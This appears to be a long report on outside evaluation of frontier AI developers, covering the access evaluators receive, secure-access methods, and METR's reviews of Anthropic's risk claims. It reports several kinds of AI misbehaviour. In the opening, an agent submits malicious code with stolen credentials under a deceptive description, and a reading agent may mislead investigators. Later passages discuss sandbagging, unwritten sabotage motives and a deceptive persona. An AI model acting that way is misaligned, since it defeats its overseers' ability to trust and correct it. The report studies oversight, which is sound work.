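The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. On their first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board.

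Their biggest difficulty was with the AI agents that did the reading. One missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The AI agents that did the reading produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that its output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

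They also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI had deactivated and said its own researchers couldn't use either. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope. The investigation therefore used rollouts to study what the agents did and why, and did not establish the cause in training. Still, assessing a training run would require many of the same skills.

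### Can outsiders tell a normal record from an abnormal one?

The objection from tacit knowledge is that outside evaluators may lack what people learn by doing a job and rarely write down. For example, a sudden rise in a model's scores during training could mean that it has learned something useful, that the grader has broken, or that the model has found a way to cheat. An engineer who has watched dozens of frontier runs might recognise which it is from the shape of the curve, while someone who has never run one might panic over a harmless oddity or overlook a serious one.

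Apollo accepts much of this. It concedes that developers have more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly acquire. It also describes a vicious circle in which outsiders can't become experts at assessing training runs without seeing some, and developers are reluctant to show something so sensitive to people who aren't yet experts.

Evaluators can get some of the knowledge by hiring people who have worked at developers. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. People who have run this kind of training know what a log normally contains and which records to ask for. But their knowledge goes out of date, much as weapon designers' skills faded after testing ended.

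Evaluators can also practise on smaller models. They can give an open-weight model a faulty grader, watch it learn to cheat, and see how the cheating shows up in the scores and rollouts. This will teach them to recognise the basic patterns, but some problems may appear only in frontier models or at a larger scale. A small experiment would probably not have prepared anyone for 1,200 agents organising themselves on a message board.

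OpenAI's experience with frontier models hadn't prepared it for that either. Its understanding of the incident was still changing while the outsiders were there. In another recent study, OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about how people will evaluate them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, a result it described as somewhat surprising. Builders' intuitions are more useful for faults they have seen before, such as a broken grader, than for the new kinds of misbehaviour that outside assessors most need to find.

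The Hugging Face investigators made at least one mistake that an insider might have avoided. They thought a recurring term on the message board referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also had to ask how OpenAI had put together the transcripts. More time, more data and conversations with staff were enough to correct these problems. The errors that worried them most came from the AI agents they used to read the transcripts, and a developer using the same agents would have had similar trouble.

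A training practice can be normal without being safe. A developer's engineers may know that every run involves a few rounds of adding nicer-looking reasoning to the training data, but that wouldn't answer Apollo's worry that the practice teaches models to hide things. A developer's staff also know mainly what is normal at their own company, whereas an evaluator who works with several developers could compare them, if the developers allowed it.

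So the objection is a good reason to have the developer's engineers explain their records, and to be cautious when an outsider says a run looks fine. It is a weaker reason to think outsiders can't recognise a serious problem when they have the records and enough time. A developer could test this by giving outside assessors and its own engineers the records of several old runs, including some with faults those engineers had not worked on, and comparing what each group found. Apollo already suggests starting with old runs, because a leak from them would harm the developer less.

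## What access evaluators have now, and how deeper access could be made secure

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work inside the companies and see some of the records behind their models. Earlier evaluators had mostly queried a nearly finished model remotely, often for a week or two. The new arrangements differ so much that a common scale helps in comparing them.

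### The levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues proposed such a scale in January 2026. Each of its three levels specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Training data | Topics and sources the developer left out | Share of the data with both harmful and harmless uses | Detailed contents, how the developer selected them, controlled searches |
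| How the product runs | Standing instructions to the model, and its tools | Sampling settings, tool configurations | Design of the scaffold |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about results | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and known weaknesses | Thresholds and error rates of the filters | Direct access to the classifiers |
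| When it might be suitable | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

A statement at AL1 can be as short as a yes or no. In 2025, for example, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can learn of a big mistake from such an attestation, but can't use it to check how the company got its own results.

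Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples counts as grey-box access. It counts as white-box access only if the evaluator can also choose the loss function, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. Querying checkpoints counts as black-box access, so an evaluator could query every checkpoint from a training run and still have only AL1 access to the model.

Charnock and colleagues designed the scale for tests of dangerous capabilities. Its entries on training mostly concern datasets, and it has no category for RL rewards, logs of interventions or conversations with engineers. The scale fits the newest arrangements rather badly, because their main attraction is access to this kind of information.

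### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will see much of this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

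Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA describes the last exception more narrowly, as "certain model architecture details".

METR can probably judge most claims about training and monitoring without knowing how many layers a model has. But some architectural choices affect safety directly. If Anthropic built a model that did more of its reasoning in its activations and less in text, monitoring the chain of thought would become less useful, and METR would need to know about the change.

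Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes a report METR has already published based on deep access to Anthropic. The report covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and some of its key findings are redacted.

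METR's other employees can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes it harder for METR to compare Anthropic's training with OpenAI's.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

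Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

These terms came out of a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

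### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said public reports from independent assessors would show people more clearly how AI companies manage risk, and that assessors might find failures it had not anticipated. It also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which AI companies promised to accept outside assessment. In ITPro's view, political pressure forced OpenAI to act. California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control".

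Apollo has the broadest assignment, covering four claims about subversion. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They can query checkpoints and see relevant code, datasets and RL rollouts, including the rewards and any available reasoning. OpenAI will also provide records of how it intervened in training. This access covers most of the records an assessor needs to check whether training rewarded a behaviour.

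However, Apollo can use this access only for models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it's unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo must also send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

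Apollo can't publish something it learned only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a grader was faulty for a week. Apollo must establish this from the records or ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the grader. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

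METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run and can query its checkpoints, read rollouts and see the records of OpenAI's monitors. It hopes to assess the monitors more broadly later, but the two organisations haven't agreed on the scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models with the raw chain of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also be able to read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can request more access during the pilot, and will report what they requested and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI will provide the computing, but Transluce isn't accepting payment.

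OpenAI won't let Transluce publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because companies often make their newest models available internally first. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone other than the staff under review will see them. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, partly on how test results affect release decisions.

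Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may be the deepest technical access of the four.

The table compares these arrangements with earlier ones. Placements in the last column are approximate, and a dash means the published terms are unclear on that point.

| Arrangement | Models and checkpoints | Internals | Training data and code | Contact with staff | Time | Nearest level |
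|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Much as Anthropic's risk teams have | Architecture protected | Much as Anthropic's risk teams have | Much like a colleague | — | AL3 for information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people | Selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints | — | Relevant data, rollouts, rewards and code | Employees OpenAI selects | Four months | At least AL1 for the model, up to AL3 for information on agreed questions |
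| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints from the largest RL run | — | Rollouts from that run | — | — | At least AL1 for the model, up to AL3 for information on that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models | — | Transcripts from training | Researchers OpenAI approves | Six weeks | AL1 for the model, AL2 or AL3 for information on tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models during training | Yes | — | Works with OpenAI's researchers | — | AL2 or AL3 for the model |
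| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | — | — | — | — | Information on one chapter of a risk report |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Selected models, usually before release | — | — | — | Often days | Mostly AL1 |

None of these arrangements clearly includes fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would be the most useful addition for checking claims about what a model can do, because a supervised test takes little computing and an evaluator can prepare the examples in advance.

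### Do OpenAI's agreements fulfil Altman's pledge?

Critics quickly compared the agreements with what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

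Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment. thezvi notes that OpenAI's stated reasons for the firings involved improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire the three, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

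Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the agreements reasonable as a first step. That seems fair. The agreements don't give Apollo and METR employee-like access, but should let them examine training records that outsiders have rarely seen.

But by December the agreed access was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at the organisation Nightingale thought this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke is right, Apollo can't properly assess the claim that training did not reward subversion, because a faulty grader anywhere else in the run could make the claim false without Apollo seeing it.

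### The government institutes

Governments mostly depend on developers' consent too. FedScoop reports that the American institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary and let it test models before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that both institutes continue to test the company's systems and that governments bring deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

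This expertise doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic decided not to give UK AISI its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and no British law would have let the institute require access. So an institute can build tests as good as a developer's and still be unable to run them on a new model until customers have it.

### What the law adds

The European Union has gone further. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether it complies with the law or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission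 has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

In principle, the Commission could appoint METR's or Apollo's staff and get them access that a developer had refused. But evaluators can't invoke this power themselves. It also applies to models on the European market, and may not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, depending on the case. Charnock and colleagues believe that these standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this mapping isn't in the code. A developer could therefore offer black-box access, call it best practice, and reasonably argue that it had complied.

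California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't entitle evaluators to any access.

### Why developers object to deeper access

The developers' biggest worry is theft of the weights. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer could never get the weights back. Evaluators might also leak training methods to competitors, or ways around the safeguards to attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies might pass on knowledge without meaning to. Supervising evaluators also takes staff away from other work.

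Even limited access can reveal a surprising amount. At each position in a text, the last layer of a typical model takes an activation vector h with d numbers and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights W to get a score for every possible next token:

scores = W h

The model may produce 100,000 scores, but it computes them all from the d numbers in h. An evaluator who collects the full lists of scores for somewhat more than d prompts can therefore find d, the width of the model, by calculating how many independent patterns the lists contain. Log-probabilities reveal the width in nearly the same way. A developer that wants to keep its whole architecture secret, including the width, therefore can't hand over full log-probabilities. It can't hand over raw activation vectors either, since anyone can count the numbers in them.

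Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an organisation holding a frontier model's weights would attract far more capable attackers.

Developers aren't perfectly secure either. EconoTimes relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. It is fairer to judge an evaluator by how much it adds to this risk, which depends heavily on how the developer provides access.

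### Working on the developer's premises

The simplest way to secure deeper access is for evaluators to work with the data where the company keeps it. An evaluator gets a company laptop and an account that expires when the assignment ends. The account gives access only to the files and tools the assignment requires, and the system records everything the evaluator does. The evaluator runs tests on the company's computers, and someone checks each report for secrets before it leaves the company. Other industries already use most of these precautions, including personnel screening and rooms where people can read documents but not copy them.

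This method can support any kind of work employees do, and the new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are based on it. It should add little risk to the weights, because a few vetted people join a much larger staff who already have similar access.

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the building. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If evaluators can send out only a gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take more than five years. A gigabyte still holds well over 100 million words, more than enough for reports and transcripts.

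Protecting the evaluators' independence is harder. The developer can tell what evaluators suspect from the log of what they open. Evaluators also rely on the developer's search tools and copies of the records, so they may not notice if something is missing. The Hugging Face investigators partly got around this by matching random messages to transcripts, but that worked only because they had two sets of records to compare. Evaluators who share an office and a canteen with the people they assess may also become reluctant to criticise them.

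### A controlled interface to the internals

A developer can let evaluators study a model's internals without giving them access to the weights. To use a probe, for example, an evaluator sends labelled texts through an interface, and the developer's servers train the probe and apply it to new conversations. The evaluator receives only the probe's scores and doesn't learn the model's width.

Steering and fine-tuning can work similarly, with the evaluator sending examples and settings, the servers making the change, and the evaluator then querying the altered model. Larger analyses are hard to run outside the developer's systems anyway. In the earlier example, the activations for training autoencoders on all 60 layers of a large model came to about 10 petabytes, about 5,000 times the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to protect the weights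 would also block the export of those activations.

The technology for this mostly exists, but it is unclear whether researchers can do good exploratory work through it. Interpretability researchers often change their methods after seeing something odd, and an interface can offer only the operations its designers thought of. If the developer approves each new operation by hand, researchers with a few days of access could spend them waiting.

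The evaluator also has to trust that the developer's servers did what it asked. The developer could run the probe on a different model, and the scores might still look plausible.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for this trust. It uses processors that can run a program in a protected area, often called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The processor encrypts the data in memory and holds a secret key that its manufacturer installed.

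The developer and evaluator agree on a testing program, and each inspects it. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates its hash, a short number that identifies the program because changing even one character gives a completely different number. The processor signs the hash with its key. Each side checks that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the program they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. The program decrypts both, runs the test, and releases only the results both sides agreed to share.

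The evaluator can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions, so the developer can't train its next model to answer them. This could be especially useful to a government institute with classified tests.

Whether the method is secure enough for frontier models is much less certain. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the keys that processors use to sign these statements. Developers, or the companies they rent from, have physical access to the servers, so an evaluator who distrusts the developer would need guards or cameras as well as cryptography. Both sides also have to trust the processor manufacturer.

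Secure access also poses practical difficulties. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient for large computations. A frontier model runs across many chips, and all the chips and the connections between them must be protected. Evaluators cannot easily follow up on a surprising result, because any change to the program requires another inspection.

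### Weights at a government site

A developer could instead give a copy of the weights to a government laboratory that already guards secrets. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it provided one of its reasoning models to run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists there use the model for research rather than auditing, but the arrangement shows that a developer will sometimes let its weights leave its own computers.

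For an audit, the developer would deliver the encrypted weights and the software needed to run them. The laboratory would install them on a computer not connected to the internet, and cleared evaluators would work there. They could run classified tests, fine-tune the model, record its activations and repeat any experiment without the developer watching. They could also keep the model after the developer had replaced it, to check old results.

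Holding a copy of the weights would give evaluators the most independence for claims about what a model can do and what happens inside it. It would help much less with claims about training, because evaluators would still lack the rollouts, the training data and access to the engineers. A second copy also gives thieves another target. The laboratory would need new weights every few months, before release, and the developer would have no general obligation to provide them. No developer has yet shown that it would do this routinely for an evaluator that might publish bad news.

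### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

A hash of the weights could reveal whether the developer changed the model after testing. The developer gives the evaluator the hash before testing begins. After release, the evaluator asks for the hash of the model customers are using, and the two should match. But a dishonest developer could send the old hash while running a different model. To rule this out, the servers that answer customers would have to run in secure enclaves that calculate and sign the hash themselves. These enclaves have the weaknesses already described.

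With a zero-knowledge proof, an evaluator would not have to trust the chip. The developer's software answers a question and also produces a proof that the answer came from weights with the promised hash. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that proving a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, which is too slow to do for every customer's question. An evaluator could instead ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random afterwards, but nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model.

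Evaluators can also run a simple check that needs no cryptography. They record how the tested model responds to a secret set of prompts, then send the same prompts as an ordinary customer after release. Clearly different answers suggest a different model. But the check would probably miss a small change that matters only in rare situations, and a harmless change, such as storing the weights with less precision to save memory, could cause a false alarm. Storing the weights this way would also change the hash, so evaluators would need some way to confirm that the compressed copy behaves like the original.

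Confirming that a model's weights match exactly does not verify the safeguards, standing instructions and tools around the model. For example, a hash of the weights would still have matched while Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for its contractors.

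## When outside evaluators have challenged a developer's claims

Some of the best-documented disagreements between an evaluator and a developer are in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began in 2025. METR judges separately whether it agrees with a claim and whether Anthropic has argued for it well, and the two judgments can differ a lot.

### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). A model that could do research without people might, for example, speed up the creation of more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

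Opus 4.6 already did very well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company had few useful tests left to support this claim. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed it could, and concluded that the model could not automate AI research. Because Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it also concluded that the risk was low in all of them.

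METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) questions most of the steps in this argument. The lowest answer an employee could give was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. So even if all 16 employees had chosen "unlikely" straight away, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

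Five participants did not give this answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

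The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic told them at the top that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which the company's policy requires stronger protections. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had its own reason to distrust such surveys, because in a randomised trial it ran in 2025, programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

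METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Progress could become much faster, with many of the same dangers, even if Opus 4.6 did not fully automate AI research. For example, people might still choose the direction of the research while AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had measured Opus 4.6's time horizon itself and seen early results from another test, called MirrorCode. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions and its examples of the model's mistakes made METR less worried, but METR still considered the outside evidence necessary. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion (METR, 2026).

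METR could rely on public use because Anthropic had already released the model. The same approach would not work for a model that a company uses only internally, or for a review that must be finished before release.

The review led to a small correction. In late April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the risk report as written and one that assumed Anthropic would fix its account of the survey. The fix removed one significant issue and one minor one, but left the main argument as weak as before. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and include an answer such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking measures that employees' opinions can't distort, such as how much computing the company needs to reach a given level of performance.

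### An inference that METR could not judge

METR marked as "Uncertain" Anthropic's claim that a model's inability to automate research in AI and other key fields is enough to consider the risk from automated R&D low. METR's concerns were that research could speed up greatly without full automation, and that AI research might not give an early warning for other fields. If models learned to automate dangerous biology first, a test of AI research would give no warning.

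METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the early warning, but did not investigate in depth because it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Anthropic's report had two sections on chemical and biological weapons that might have filled part of the gap, but METR did not review them. METR could still agree about the overall risk because its evidence from public use did not depend on the inference about early warning.

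To settle the question, METR would have needed different specialists as well as more access to Anthropic. SecureBio might have been able to judge the biology, and a government institute might have been able to judge the cybersecurity. Apollo Research also reached no view on this model, in its case because it didn't have enough time.

### Motives that a model does not write down

METR had already disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning in 2025, when Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its intentions, partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, even when instructed to.

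METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mainly objects that a model might not need to reason in writing about a bad motive. A model may need many written steps to plan a complicated sabotage, but none to decide to be unhelpful when nobody is checking. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought Anthropic's tests could have missed it. It considered such reasoning unlikely in Opus 4, because the model had limited abilities and earlier models had shown little sign of it. It therefore agreed that the overall risk was low.

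Some of METR's smaller objections were to Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 with malicious instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two have little to do with each other, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR answered that such a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities and wait for a better opportunity.

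These objections took only careful reading and some knowledge of how models behave. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation for other parts of the review. It sent the company a checklist of assumptions it expected its judgement to depend on, and asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early snapshots of the model. METR could not publish the checklist answers, so readers can't check this part of its work.

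Anthropic changed its report during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had already dealt with much of METR's criticism by then, so the criticism had more effect than a reader of the final review might guess. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) published reviews of both the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differ.

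Some reviews have involved less work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

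Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring its own AI development more thoroughly and to have made its models much harder to steal. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also saw the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than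 "less than two". The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could easily have thought that Anthropic was further from its threshold.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw records of training computing, staff numbers, code written and spending on AI agents. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but did not ask to run those models itself.

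The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year after) / (points gained per year before)

For example, if the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

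Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Their best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate of improvement had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

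The interviews gave this explanation mixed support. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now tried many more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees estimated in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the computers to run it.

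METR also looked for anything likely to slow progress over the next year, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no significant bottleneck. But it changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident. If METR had had only a few days, it would probably have had to publish one of its earlier views.

### Objections to METR's estimate

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord read the benchmark scores differently. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more.) Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually gives a single jump in ability. If the analysis allows for such a jump, the trend after it is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

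Scores from unreleased models matter here because they can show whether rapid progress continued after Mythos. METR had scores for three such models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a jump followed by a return to the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding the newest of them also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Three is a small sample, but no outsider could have included these models without Anthropic's help.

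METR's estimate for Anthropic also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, matching Ord's figure but for a different reason. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, or earlier benchmarks may have understated its models' abilities because rivals had tuned theirs more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its progress could slow again afterward, which would make the doubling less worrying.

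Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. Readers can't weigh this reply properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, along with some descriptions of what was missing. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

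Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too. The concern is reasonable, because any competitor would value a list of the methods behind a doubling in speed. But it also means the strongest evidence about the danger will often be what a company most wants to keep secret.

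Outsiders had tried to estimate the effect of AI on Anthropic's research without such access. In July 2026, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised a more basic problem with one of the company's staff surveys, asking what question employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. These critics could find weak points in Anthropic's public evidence but had no way to replace it with evidence of their own.

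### What changed after the November assessment

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its assessment of Anthropic's August claim. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

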